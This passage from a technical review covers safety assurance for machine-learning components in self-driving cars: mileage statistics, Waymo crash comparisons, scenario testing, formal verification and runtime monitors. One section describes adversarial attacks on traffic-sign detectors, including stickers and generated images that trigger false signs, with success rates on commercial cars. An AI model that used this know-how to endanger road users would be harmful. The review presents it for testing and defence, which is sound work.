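The method is also demanding after a single death. Claiming a rate of about 4 deaths per billion miles then requires 3.9 billion miles, even with θ = 0.9. A common Bayesian calculation that initially treats all rates as equally likely requires about 1.2 billion.

Zhao and colleagues apply the same approach to changes. Suppose the car has completed its 69 million miles, and the company then moves it to another city or installs a new version. If the assessor is 99% sure that the change made the car no more dangerous, the company needs about 19 million further miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. This is more than the first city required because the assessor began there with 90% confidence that the car met the strict target, but after the change has only the weaker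 belief that the car is no more dangerous than before.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a milder change, from winter to summer driving in the same city with the same software. In their example, hazardous conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no worse. But 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. If the assessor already has 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding the 1,000 winter ones raises confidence from 84% to 90% that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Further winter driving adds very little. They leave software changes for future work.

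### What Waymo's record can show

Waymo, a robotaxi company, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas up to June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95%. The company counts every crash regardless of fault. It takes the human crash rates from police records and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to police.

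The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety judged for itself which crashes were serious enough for a police report. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a lower rate than for human drivers. This finding and the size of the reductions are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than local drivers would have over the same distance on the same kinds of street.

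Waymo's mileage is close to the RAND figure of 275 million, but it does not pass that test, which requires no deaths and an unchanged system. Waymo pools all its software and hardware releases, and says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately. Bryan Reimer of MIT, interviewed in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026), cautions that constant changes to the software and vehicles make firm conclusions difficult. Waymo answers that recent miles make up most of the total and that studies of automatic braking also pool different products. That is a fair defence of a claim about the technology in general, but Waymo itself points to its safety case when the question is whether a particular release is safe enough.

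An average also reveals little about any one hazard. The cars had about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 expected at the human rate. Suppose 30 of the 182 happened in one kind of situation where human drivers would have had only 10. The cars would be three times as dangerous as human drivers in that situation, but the overall reduction would still be 82%.

In Waymo's breakdown by crash type, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Rear-end crashes make up about half of the Waymo total and about a sixth of the human total. Many may be cases of another driver hitting the Waymo car from behind, but the figures do not separate these cases. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, so it can include companies that publish no mileage but cannot show whether any type has become rarer. Waymo's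 reduction in injury crashes also differed by city. It was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles.

The comparison covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about how the cars behave at a closed freeway lane, the hazard over which California barred them from freeways in November 2026. Sataua reports that, according to the company, the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, a count of injury crashes would not include them even if it covered freeways.

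### Performance by situation

Averages cause the same problem for a single component. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) trained a current version of the YOLO object detector on a public collection of driving images and measured how many of the people in other images it found. They then broke down the results by weather and time of day.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall |
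|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

The overall figure is accurate for the detector's performance on clear days but very inaccurate for fog at dawn or dusk. The detector encountered so few people in fog that those results hardly affect the total.

CUBICS estimates the detector's recall separately for each situation and updates the estimates as results come in. If the detector finds r objects and misses s, the estimated recall is (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2), as if the tester had begun with one success and one failure. This starting assumption matters most when data are scarce. The test images contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The plain recall would be zero, but CUBICS gives one third and marks the estimate as highly uncertain.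 Changing the starting assumption from pessimistic to optimistic raises the estimate for people in fog at dawn or dusk from 0.22 to 0.28 but barely changes the one for clear days.

A car in service may be unable to identify the weather with certainty. If the estimated probability of rain is 80%, CUBICS counts 0.8 of each result toward rain and 0.2 toward dry weather. But errors in identifying the weather can seriously distort the results. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to foggy dawns, even small amounts made the detector look noticeably better in fog.

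They estimate recall in fog at dawn or dusk at 25%, which is hardly adequate, yet they treat it as a case where recall looks adequate but the evidence is thin. If the 22 results were independent, the true recall would probably lie between about 8% and 45%, well below the figure for clear days. But several of the people in those results may appear in the same photograph, so the true recall may be even less certain. Their advice to keep the system out of such conditions, or collect more data there first, is sound either way.

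### Combinations of conditions

Dividing results by two conditions is manageable, but the AMLAS robustness requirement for stop signs has six. Three have four levels and three have three levels, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Software testers often reduce the number of tests with pairwise testing, in which every pair of values from two different conditions occurs together in at least one test. Rain and fog, with four levels each, make 16 pairs, and a test can contain only one of them, so pairwise testing needs at least 16 tests. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) gave good grounds for the method in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*. One or two conditions triggered most of the faults in the conventional software they examined, and no fault needed more than six.

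A stop-sign detector may not follow that pattern. It could cope with any two of darkness, fog and a half-hidden sign, yet fail when all three occur together. The six factors allow 847 combinations of three values. Each test contains 20 of them, so 16 tests cover at most 320 and leave more than half untested. Covering all 847 takes at least 64 tests.

Pairwise testing's other weakness is that it uses one test per combination. That is enough for a program that always fails when a certain pair of settings occurs together, but a detector that misses a tenth of signs in heavy rain will pass a single test there nine times out of ten. To show a miss rate below 5% in every combination, a tester would need 59 images without a miss for each of the 1,728 combinations, or about 102,000 images. Even a detector that misses only 2% of signs in every combination would fail this test in about 70% of the combinations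 by chance, so a workable plan has to use still more images and allow some misses.

Real projects therefore concentrate on the combinations of conditions that the hazard analysis identifies, such as a low sun behind a faded sign. Verification data weighted towards difficult cases, as AMLAS requires, help testers find weaknesses, but the overall score on those data is not a failure rate. To calculate a failure rate, testers have to measure each situation separately and weight the results by how often the car will encounter it, as in the formula for p above.

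The six factors also leave a lot out. Galibert and colleagues note that a disturbance can affect the pixels of an image, the general conditions, an object, the scene or a whole sequence of events. Fog and glare are general conditions. Testing different levels of rain would not uncover problems with a stop sign printed on an advertisement (an unusual object), its reflection in a shop window (an unusual scene) or a road worker who turns a sign round as the car arrives (an unusual sequence).

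Testers can estimate how often they will meet something new. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter brings a new kind of surprise is k/n, where n is the number of independent encounters so far and k is the number of kinds of surprise seen exactly once. If a self-driving car has met 25 such kinds in 50,000 encounters, the estimate is 1 in 2,000. That is a reason to keep a safety driver on board for longer, although it is not a crash rate, since the car may handle most surprises well.

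### The fog curve

Another way to test an extreme is to increase one disturbance gradually until the component no longer meets its requirement. Paterson and colleagues illustrate this with fog. A program adds artificial fog to the verification images at a level ε, and the tester plots the detector's mean average precision against ε. In their example curve, which was not measured on a real detector, the score drops below the required 0.90 once ε passes 0.5. They argue that if fog on the car's routes stays below that level, the detector meets the robustness requirement.

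To use such a result, engineers have to know what 0.5 means on a road. In a simple model of fog, each pixel becomes a mixture:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × fog colour

At 0.5, everything in the picture has lost half its contrast. In real fog, distant objects lose more contrast than near ones, because contrast falls by a constant proportion with every metre. By the usual formula for visibility, a sign 80 metres away has lost half its contrast when visibility is about 350 metres, which is fairly light fog. At a visibility of 60 metres, the same sign has lost about 98%. A real detector with this curve would be unreliable at 80 metres in ordinary fog. The car would have to slow down enough to react to signs at a shorter distance, or stay off the road.

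The score is also an average over many images, so the detector will miss some signs long before the curve crosses the line. Paterson and colleagues want the detector to be at least as good in fog as a highly competent driver, but the curve compares it only with the fixed requirement. Comparing it with human performance would require showing the same foggy images to people.

### Why neuron coverage disappointed

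Code coverage reveals almost nothing about a neural network, so in 2017 Pei and colleagues proposed a replacement called neuron coverage in *DeepXplore*. A network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which outputs a number. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The idea was that a set of tests with higher coverage would explore more of the network's behaviour and so find more errors.

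In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues found that tests generated to increase neuron coverage detected fewer defects, looked less natural and led the network to favour certain answers.

Neuron coverage is probably less informative than branch coverage because a branch in a program represents a decision that a programmer wrote, so an untested branch is a definite gap. A single neuron usually has no such meaning, and the network's output depends on how many neurons act together. A small set of varied photographs can activate most neurons at least once without including a single half-hidden sign in fog. Coverage of the operating domain is more useful because if no test includes a wet road at night, the gap is clear.

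### Scenarios and simulated traffic

Scenario testing can show what the car does next, which tests on single images cannot. Engineers describe a short traffic sequence and leave some quantities open. For example, a van might cut in 5 to 40 metres ahead, travelling up to 15 metres a second slower than the car. The engineers then run many versions in a simulator or on a track, with a fixed criterion for passing, such as never coming within a metre of the van.

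The share of tests passed also can't be read as a crash rate, because engineers who spread their tests evenly over the range of conditions will try five-metre cut-ins far more often than drivers make them. They can correct for this with importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and then gives each crash less weight. Suppose that a dangerous cut-in occurs in 1 of 100,000 real encounters and the car crashes in 5% of them. A simulation that matched real traffic would produce one crash in two million encounters. If the simulator makes the cut-in happen in every tenth encounter, it produces one crash in 200. The cut-in is then 10,000 times more common than in real traffic, so each crash counts as 0.0001 of a crash, and the estimated rate is still one in two million.

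Feng and colleagues made this approach work for complicated traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained the simulated vehicles around the car to make dangerous moves when these mattered most, and left long uneventful stretches out of the training. They also drove a real automated car on test tracks while a computer fed it simulated traffic. Their method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulated driving.

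Later work simulates more varied traffic. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates whole traffic environments and can produce dangerous events that nobody scripted. In about 6,000 runs, the planner in Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulator gave the planner the correct positions of all surrounding objects, so the figure doesn't include the effects of perception errors. A team could use such a test to find faults in a planner, but not to support claims about the detector that supplies its input.

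An acceleration factor is only as trustworthy as the assumed frequencies. If the dangerous cut-in is ten times as common as the engineers assumed, the true crash rate from it is ten times their estimate. The estimate also omits any danger missing from the simulator, however many runs the team adds. There is no agreed point at which to stop scenario testing. Salako and Muhammad cite a call for firmer statistical rules on when to stop, how much risk then remains and how faithful the simulation has to be.

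In a guided search, engineers look for failures instead of estimating a failure rate. An optimisation program runs a scenario, measures how close the car came to a collision, changes the starting conditions and tries again, keeping the changes that brought the car closer to a collision. This can find in hours a failure that random tests would miss for months. However, the search may return hundreds of variations on one failure, or a collision that no driver could have avoided. If it finds no failures, there may still be some that this program did not find in the time it had.

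### From the simulator to the road

A team can measure how well simulated results carry over by repeating some of the tests with a real car. Fremont and colleagues did so in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), with a pedestrian crossing in front of an automated car. On the track, 62.5% of the tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe. The number of runs was small and the technology has since changed, but the simulator was a good way to choose which tests to run on the track. It was weaker as evidence of safety, because about one in fifteen of its safe results was wrong.

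How well simulator results carry over to the road probably depends on which part of the car is being tested. Distances, speeds and braking follow well-known physics, so a planner that brakes too late in a good simulator will probably do so on a road. Camera images are harder to simulate. Synthetic rain may lack the smeared windscreen and reflections that cause detection errors on real roads, and may contain artefacts that no camera would record. Developers can test whether a detector's results carry over by photographing signs in real rain, recreating the same views in the simulator and comparing which signs the detector misses.

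Some developers base simulations on real events instead of invented ones. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The results depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted to a car that behaved differently. A more important limitation is that every case is a crash that human drivers had, so the simulations cannot reveal mistakes that people seldom make but software might.

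## How is the component tested against deliberate attack?

Failure rates from ordinary testing depend on how often each condition occurs, but an attacker can choose the condition. If one sticker pattern in a billion makes the component miss a stop sign, random tests will almost certainly not include that pattern, but an attacker who searches for it may find it and put it on a real sign. Testers therefore have to look for the worst input an attacker could produce.

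### The threat model

Testers begin with a threat model, which sets out what the attacker can change, what they know about the component, and which recorded hazard the attack would cause. Someone with access to the camera's data can alter individual pixels. Someone on the pavement can only alter the scene, for example by putting stickers on a sign or hanging up a poster. (An attacker who can alter the training data is a matter for the lineage checks.)

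A white-box attacker knows the network's weights. A black-box attacker has to work without them, usually by developing the attack on a similar public model and hoping it will also work on the target. Developers have the weights of their own detector, so they should test it as white-box attackers. If they can't fool it, an outsider with less information will usually find it even harder.

An attack endangers people only if it leads to a hazard. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) includes attack goals that meet this condition: the car brakes because it reads a speed sign as the lowest limit, speeds because it reads the highest, or ignores a stop sign because it reads a speed limit. An attack that makes the car read one wildlife warning as another may be just as successful technically, but it probably doesn't belong in a hazard log.

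The threat model should also include cruder attacks. Someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can remove it, which also causes human drivers to miss the stop. Stickers that make the component misread the sign are a separate problem mainly because people may still recognise the sign and see no reason to report it. A map of known signs would help against both attacks.

### Searching for the worst input

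An adversarial input can be written as x + δ, an ordinary input x plus the attacker's change δ. The worst one within a permitted size ε is the solution to:

maximise L(h(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here h is the network, y is the right answer, L is the loss function and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. Size can mean the largest change to any single pixel value, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

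Testers usually look for this input with a gradient search. The attack program calculates how the loss responds to each pixel and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss, leaving the model's weights unchanged. After each step, it scales back any change that exceeds the permitted size. It repeats the search from other starting points because any one search can get stuck.

A search for attacks that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that it shows only that one attack failed, and that stronger attacks later broke many published defences. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 60 test problems from an annual contest for programs that check neural networks. Some contained a planted error that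 ordinary gradient search has trouble finding. A simple program that relied on gradient search found none of these errors, while the most successful program found 45.

### From pixels to printed signs

Digital attacks are easy to test because a program can alter thousands of recorded frames. On real driving videos, the attack in *UniAda* (2026) shifted a driving network's outputs by an average of 3.54 degrees for steering and 11 km/h for speed. But a recording can't show how such an error would develop on the road. When a real car steers three degrees off course, its camera captures a different next frame, and the car may then correct itself or drift further.

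Tests of whole systems have given mixed results. In *AD²* (2026), interfering with only some of the camera's frames made simulated cars drive significantly worse. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss over 70% of objects but had no effect on the complete driving system. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) covers 72 disturbances that were not designed as attacks. Some of them hardly affected results on recorded camera data but made a real car's control unstable. Digital tests can therefore find candidate attacks, but testers need the whole car to learn which ones cause a hazard.

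A physical attack also has to work after printing and across changes in distance, viewing angle and light. Attackers prepare for this by maximising the model's average loss over many simulated views of the object. The attack can still fail at a distance. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) found that success fell as the camera moved away, but its test signs were printed on A4 paper and were much smaller than real ones.

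The best-known early example is RP₂, a 2018 attack that used printed stickers to disguise a stop sign. Its reported success rate was 63.5% against the detector the stickers were designed for, but only 18.9% against a model not used in designing them. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition.

### Four commercial cars

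Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether such attacks work on commercially sold cars (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025). They reproduced RP₂ and two later sticker attacks, developed the stickers on two public detectors, and tried them on four recent cars from leading US brands. Each car drove at 5 mph towards a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

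Only 2 of the 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign worked, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar models. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, so the low average understates the risk for that car.

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the low average. Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had passed it, even if it was visible for only a second and then disappeared for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work throughout the approach, whereas a false sign only has to work once. Suppose the sign is in view for m periods, each long enough for the car to memorise it, and the attack works in each period with an independent probability x. Then:

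- chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ
- chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If x is 0.5 and m is 5, the chances are 3% and 97%. Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the car that two attacks worked on had this memory, while the only car without it resisted all six attacks the team tried.

The study may also underestimate the danger on a real road. The car had many more chances to recognise the sign at 5 mph, when covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds, than it would at 30 mph, when it takes less than 4 seconds. If stickers hide a sign with 90% probability in each second, the formula gives them a 9% chance of success at 5 mph and about 68% at 30 mph. Three runs in which an attack failed show with 95% confidence only that it works less than about 63% of the time.

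The definition of success is also a problem, because an attack counts as failed even if the car displays the stop sign only at the last moment. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 13 metres to stop, even with hard braking. When Wang and colleagues tested RP₂ on the detector it was designed for, the stickers hid the sign in almost every frame at 20 to 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. If a car at that speed first recognised the sign at 8 metres, it would enter the junction, but the attack would still count as failed.

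False signs have since transferred better to commercial cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but like traffic signs to a detector. The pictures worked 83.3% of the time on average in physical tests at various distances, angles and light levels. They worked 97% of the time on two commercial systems whose inner workings the team did not know. In tests of a complete driving system, they caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time.

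This corresponds to the hazard of braking hard on a motorway with a lorry close behind. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard or the back of a van, where an inspection of road signs would not find it. A manufacturer that tests only for hidden signs would miss this attack, which now looks easier than hiding a sign.

### Proof by formal verification

Formal verification can rule out every attack within a stated set of inputs. A verification program takes a range for each input, calculates the range of possible outputs layer by layer, and checks whether that range includes a forbidden output.

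The calculated ranges are often too wide. Suppose part of a network subtracts a value between 0 and 1 from itself. The answer is always 0, but simple range arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1. If the verifier splits the input range in half and repeats the calculation for each half, the result narrows to between −0.5 and 0.5. The verifier keeps splitting until it proves the property, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

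The classic example is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, for which researchers trained 45 small networks. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. One property to check might be that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Ten such properties give 186 checks across the networks. When researchers first ran these checks, some took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. In 2026, three of the 13 competing programs settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved that the property held in 139 checks and found violations in the other 47.

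The contest's other problems give an idea of what verifiers can now handle.

| Network | Size | Permitted change | Best result by one program |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters | Ranges of flight conditions | 139 of 186 proved, 47 violated |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | Small changes to pixels | 66 of 72 proved |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Up to 1 to 15 levels per pixel value | 0 of 45 proved, 36 violated |
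| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | Tiny camera movements | 93 of 100 proved, 6 violated |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million parameters | From one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 proved |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Verifiers proved every property of the largest network, though some of those properties let only a single pixel change. In 45 checks on the much smaller traffic-sign classifiers, they proved nothing, even though two of those classifiers read over 95% of German signs correctly. The checks cover only nine images, but they are still a reason not to treat accuracy as evidence of robustness. The object detector's images contain only about 8,000 values each, far fewer than a high-definition frame.

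Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but this may reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list a classifier that is right on 83.5% of small, unaltered photographs, and provably right on 66.0% if each pixel value may change by up to 2 levels out of 255. A version trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels is right on only 57.2% of unaltered photographs. A sign detector with a similar loss of accuracy would probably cause more harm through its ordinary errors than attackers would.

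Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 programs, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, gave none. An assessor should have a second verifier confirm the result and check that the proof covers the installed model, not the version before conversion.

### Randomised smoothing

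Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee that applies to networks of any size because it relies only on their outputs. A program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, has the network classify them, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image can't overturn a clear majority, because the noisy copies of the changed image would be statistically very similar to those of the original.

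The answer stays the same for every change smaller than the radius R, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes:

R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The winning class has a probability of at least p_A, and every other class has a probability of at most p_B. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In the worst case, all the remaining probability belongs to one rival, so p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A of at least 0.99:

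R = 0.25 × 2.326 ≈ 0.58

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from samples. If the network gives the same answer for all 688 noisy copies, p_A is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. The arithmetic is the same as for trials without a failure.

Larger radii need many more copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 per photograph, which took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware. A vote among only 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but a camera running at 30 frames a second delivers a new frame every 0.03 seconds. With σ = 0.25, their classifier was right on 67% of photographs, and provably right within a radius of 0.5 on 49%. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so it doesn't cover a car that runs the network once per frame.

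### What a pixel guarantee means on the road

A radius of 0.58 is very small in practice. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. The radius allows a change of about 15 levels out of 255 in 100 of those values, or less than half a level in every value. Brightening the whole image by 1% is a change of 3.9, almost seven times the radius. A sticker that turns 50 pixels from black to white is a change of about 12. Both changes fall outside the guarantee, although the classifier may well still classify the images correctly.

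The guarantee covers an attacker who makes tiny changes to the camera's data. But an attacker with that much access has no reason to keep the changes tiny, because nobody is looking at the pixels. The guarantee is therefore better evidence that slight sensor noise will not change the component's output than that the car can withstand an attack.

Guarantees are more useful for safety when they concern physical quantities, as they do for ACAS Xu. Such proofs are still at an early stage for cameras. The indoor classifiers in the table had to withstand camera shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car travelling at 20 metres a second covers in half a millionth of a second.

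Another problem in the contest used a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The problem's designers connected an image generator to the controller, so a verifier could work with ranges of the aircraft's position and heading instead of pixels. Engineers can compare these ranges directly with a hazard such as leaving the taxiway. Several programs proved 59 of the 60 properties and found a violation of the other. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and it may never produce a sticker or a patch of glare.

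### Normal, edge and adversarial testing compared

Galibert and colleagues point out that EASA's guidance treats both edge cases and adversarial inputs as matters of robustness. A safety case should still present the test results for each separately, because they support different claims and testers stop each kind of testing for different reasons.

| | Normal testing | Edge testing | Adversarial testing |
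|---|---|---|---|
| Source of inputs | A representative sample of the operating domain | Hazard analysis, combinations of rare conditions, guided searches in a simulator | Gradient search within the threat model, then physical attacks on the whole car |
| Claim supported | The failure rate in ordinary use is below a stated limit | The component meets its requirements in the listed rare conditions | The attacks tried did not cause the hazard; with a proof, no change within the stated limit alters the answer |
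| Stopping rule | The number of trials set in advance for the required rate and confidence | Every listed condition has had its planned trials; no agreed rule for unlisted ones | The agreed attack methods, steps and restarts are used up, or the verifier finishes |
| Main blind spot | Rare conditions and deliberately chosen inputs | Conditions that nobody listed | Stronger searches and attacks outside the threat model |

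## How is it noticed in operation that conditions no longer match what was assured?

Roads, patients, sensors and software keep changing after the tests end. A mismatch with the assured conditions can go unnoticed for months, because a model given unsuitable input still returns an answer in the usual form. Monitors inside a car or aircraft check individual frames and can trigger a safe response within a second. Manufacturers and hospitals also compare weeks of records to find slower changes.

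### What can change

Different things can change when operating conditions diverge from those assured. In the examples below, x is an input and y is its correct answer. The distribution p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) describes how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input.

- The system leaves its operating domain. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from the University of York, give the example of a car designed for US roads that someone imports into Britain, where the road layouts, vehicles and weather differ.
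- The mix of inputs shifts. A robotaxi company adds night shifts, so a detector trained mostly on daytime images now receives mostly dark ones. Here p(x) has changed but p(y|x) has not, because a stop sign is still a stop sign at night.
- The relation between input and correct answer shifts. COVID-19 changed how strongly a fever pointed to bacterial sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, according to Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. Here p(y|x) has changed.
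- A sensor or an upstream program changes. A routine update to a hospital's records software can alter the definition of a variable, while the model goes on treating it as before.

Engineers need to know which of these changes has happened because the remedies differ. Training on more night images may improve the robotaxi's detector, but training on more pre-pandemic patient records would not have prepared a sepsis model for COVID-19. After a software update, engineers may need to correct the data feed rather than the model. Several changes often occur together. The pandemic, for example, altered both who was in hospital and what their symptoms meant.

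People's behaviour can also diverge from what was assured. Finlayson and colleagues cite radiologists who relied so heavily on software for reading mammograms that they became worse at finding disease themselves.

A monitor may also raise an alarm when nothing has changed. Hodge and colleagues describe a rare traffic sign that is within the operating domain but appears in only a few training images. This gap in the training data existed at release and is revealed when a car first passes such a sign.

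### What each monitor can detect

| Monitor | What it detects | Typical delay | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-domain check | Measured conditions outside their limits | Seconds | Conditions that nobody measures |
| Unfamiliar-input detector | Inputs unlike the training data | One frame to a second | Errors on familiar-looking inputs |
| Uncertainty estimate | Answers with low or conflicting scores | One frame to a second | Confident errors |
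| Plausibility check | Conflict with another sensor, a map or earlier frames | One frame to a few seconds | Errors that both sources share |
| Statistical test on batches | A shift in the inputs or outputs as a whole | Hours to months | Rare dangers, and whether the shift does harm |
| Comparison with true outcomes | Actual errors, whatever their cause | Days to months | Cases whose outcome nobody learns |

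An operating-domain check compares measurements with fixed limits, such as a maximum rainfall. In a more elaborate version by Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, a self-parking car feeds live readings of rain, fog and light, along with the detector's own uncertainty, into a Bayesian network. The network, a diagram of causes with a probability attached to each link, estimates how likely the detector is to be working correctly.

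To build a detector of unfamiliar inputs, engineers run the training images through the network and record the numbers that one of its last layers produces for each image. Call this list of numbers z, its average over the training images μ, and the table of how the numbers vary together Σ. A common measure of how far a new frame lies from the training data is the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

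The monitor computes a value d, which works like a count of standard deviations, and raises an alarm when d exceeds a threshold. Another method uses an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress the training images and rebuild them. If it rebuilds a new image badly, that image is probably unlike the training images. Wrong labels weaken these monitors as well as the model. Hodge and colleagues cite a test of 20 detection methods in which unreliable training labels clearly reduced overall performance.

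The simplest uncertainty estimate is the probability that a classifier assigns to its top-ranked answer. The system can raise an alarm when this falls below, say, 0.7. The estimate takes almost no computation, but networks often assign very high probabilities to wrong answers. Developers can instead train several networks separately and treat differences between their outputs as a warning.

Plausibility checks compare the model's output with knowledge from outside the model. For example, a map may show a stop sign where the detector reports none, or a radar may report an obstacle that the camera missed. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, describe a monitor that looks for bounding boxes of abnormal size, labels that flip between frames and objects that suddenly disappear. They also warn that most methods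 for detecting unfamiliar inputs were built for models that label a whole image, and that few exist for object detectors such as the stop-sign detector.

EASA's guidance treats a model's internal representation of the situation as worth monitoring, along with its input and output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a way to monitor that representation. Researchers first identify the internal features the landing system relies on for its answer. If those features are absent for a given image, the system discards the answer, even if the image looks normal and the output looks confident.

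### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A detector of unfamiliar inputs does not directly detect errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured the difference by simulating a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which was possible because they knew where every test image came from. They used 54 scenarios, pairing each of two network designs with 27 sets of foreign or altered images.

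In the 18 scenarios with kinds of object the network had never learned, the perfect detector typically caught less than 93% of the network's errors. The errors it missed were on ordinary test images. It did even worse in the scenarios with blurred, brightened or pixelated images or adversarial attacks.

Even 93% overstates what to expect on the road, because these tests contain far more unfamiliar images than a car would normally meet. Suppose a detector errs on 5% of familiar frames, and 1 frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar and always produces an error. Then 10,000 frames contain about 500 errors on familiar frames and one on an unfamiliar frame, so a perfect monitor for unfamiliar inputs would catch only about one error in 500.

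A monitor that rejected every altered input would reject many correct answers. When Guérin and colleagues moderately brightened a set of small photographs, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. Rejecting all the brightened photographs would discard four correct answers for every wrong one.

They conclude that developers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same criterion. That is right for comparing monitors, but detecting unfamiliar inputs is still useful in a safety case. If a car meets a kind of scene that no test covered, there is no evidence for trusting the component's output, even if it happens to be correct. Dario and colleagues therefore treat monitors for the operating domain, unfamiliar inputs and model errors as complementary.

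### A thousand false alarms an hour

A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. Suppose that 1 frame in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, and that a monitor catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of familiar frames. In an average hour:

- real alarms = 10.8 × 0.95 ≈ 10
- false alarms = 107,989 × 0.01 ≈ 1,080
- share of alarms that are real = 10 ÷ 1,090 ≈ 0.9%

A car that braked at every alarm would brake about every three seconds. Catching all the unfamiliar frames instead of 95% of them would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag no more than about 1 familiar frame in 10,000.

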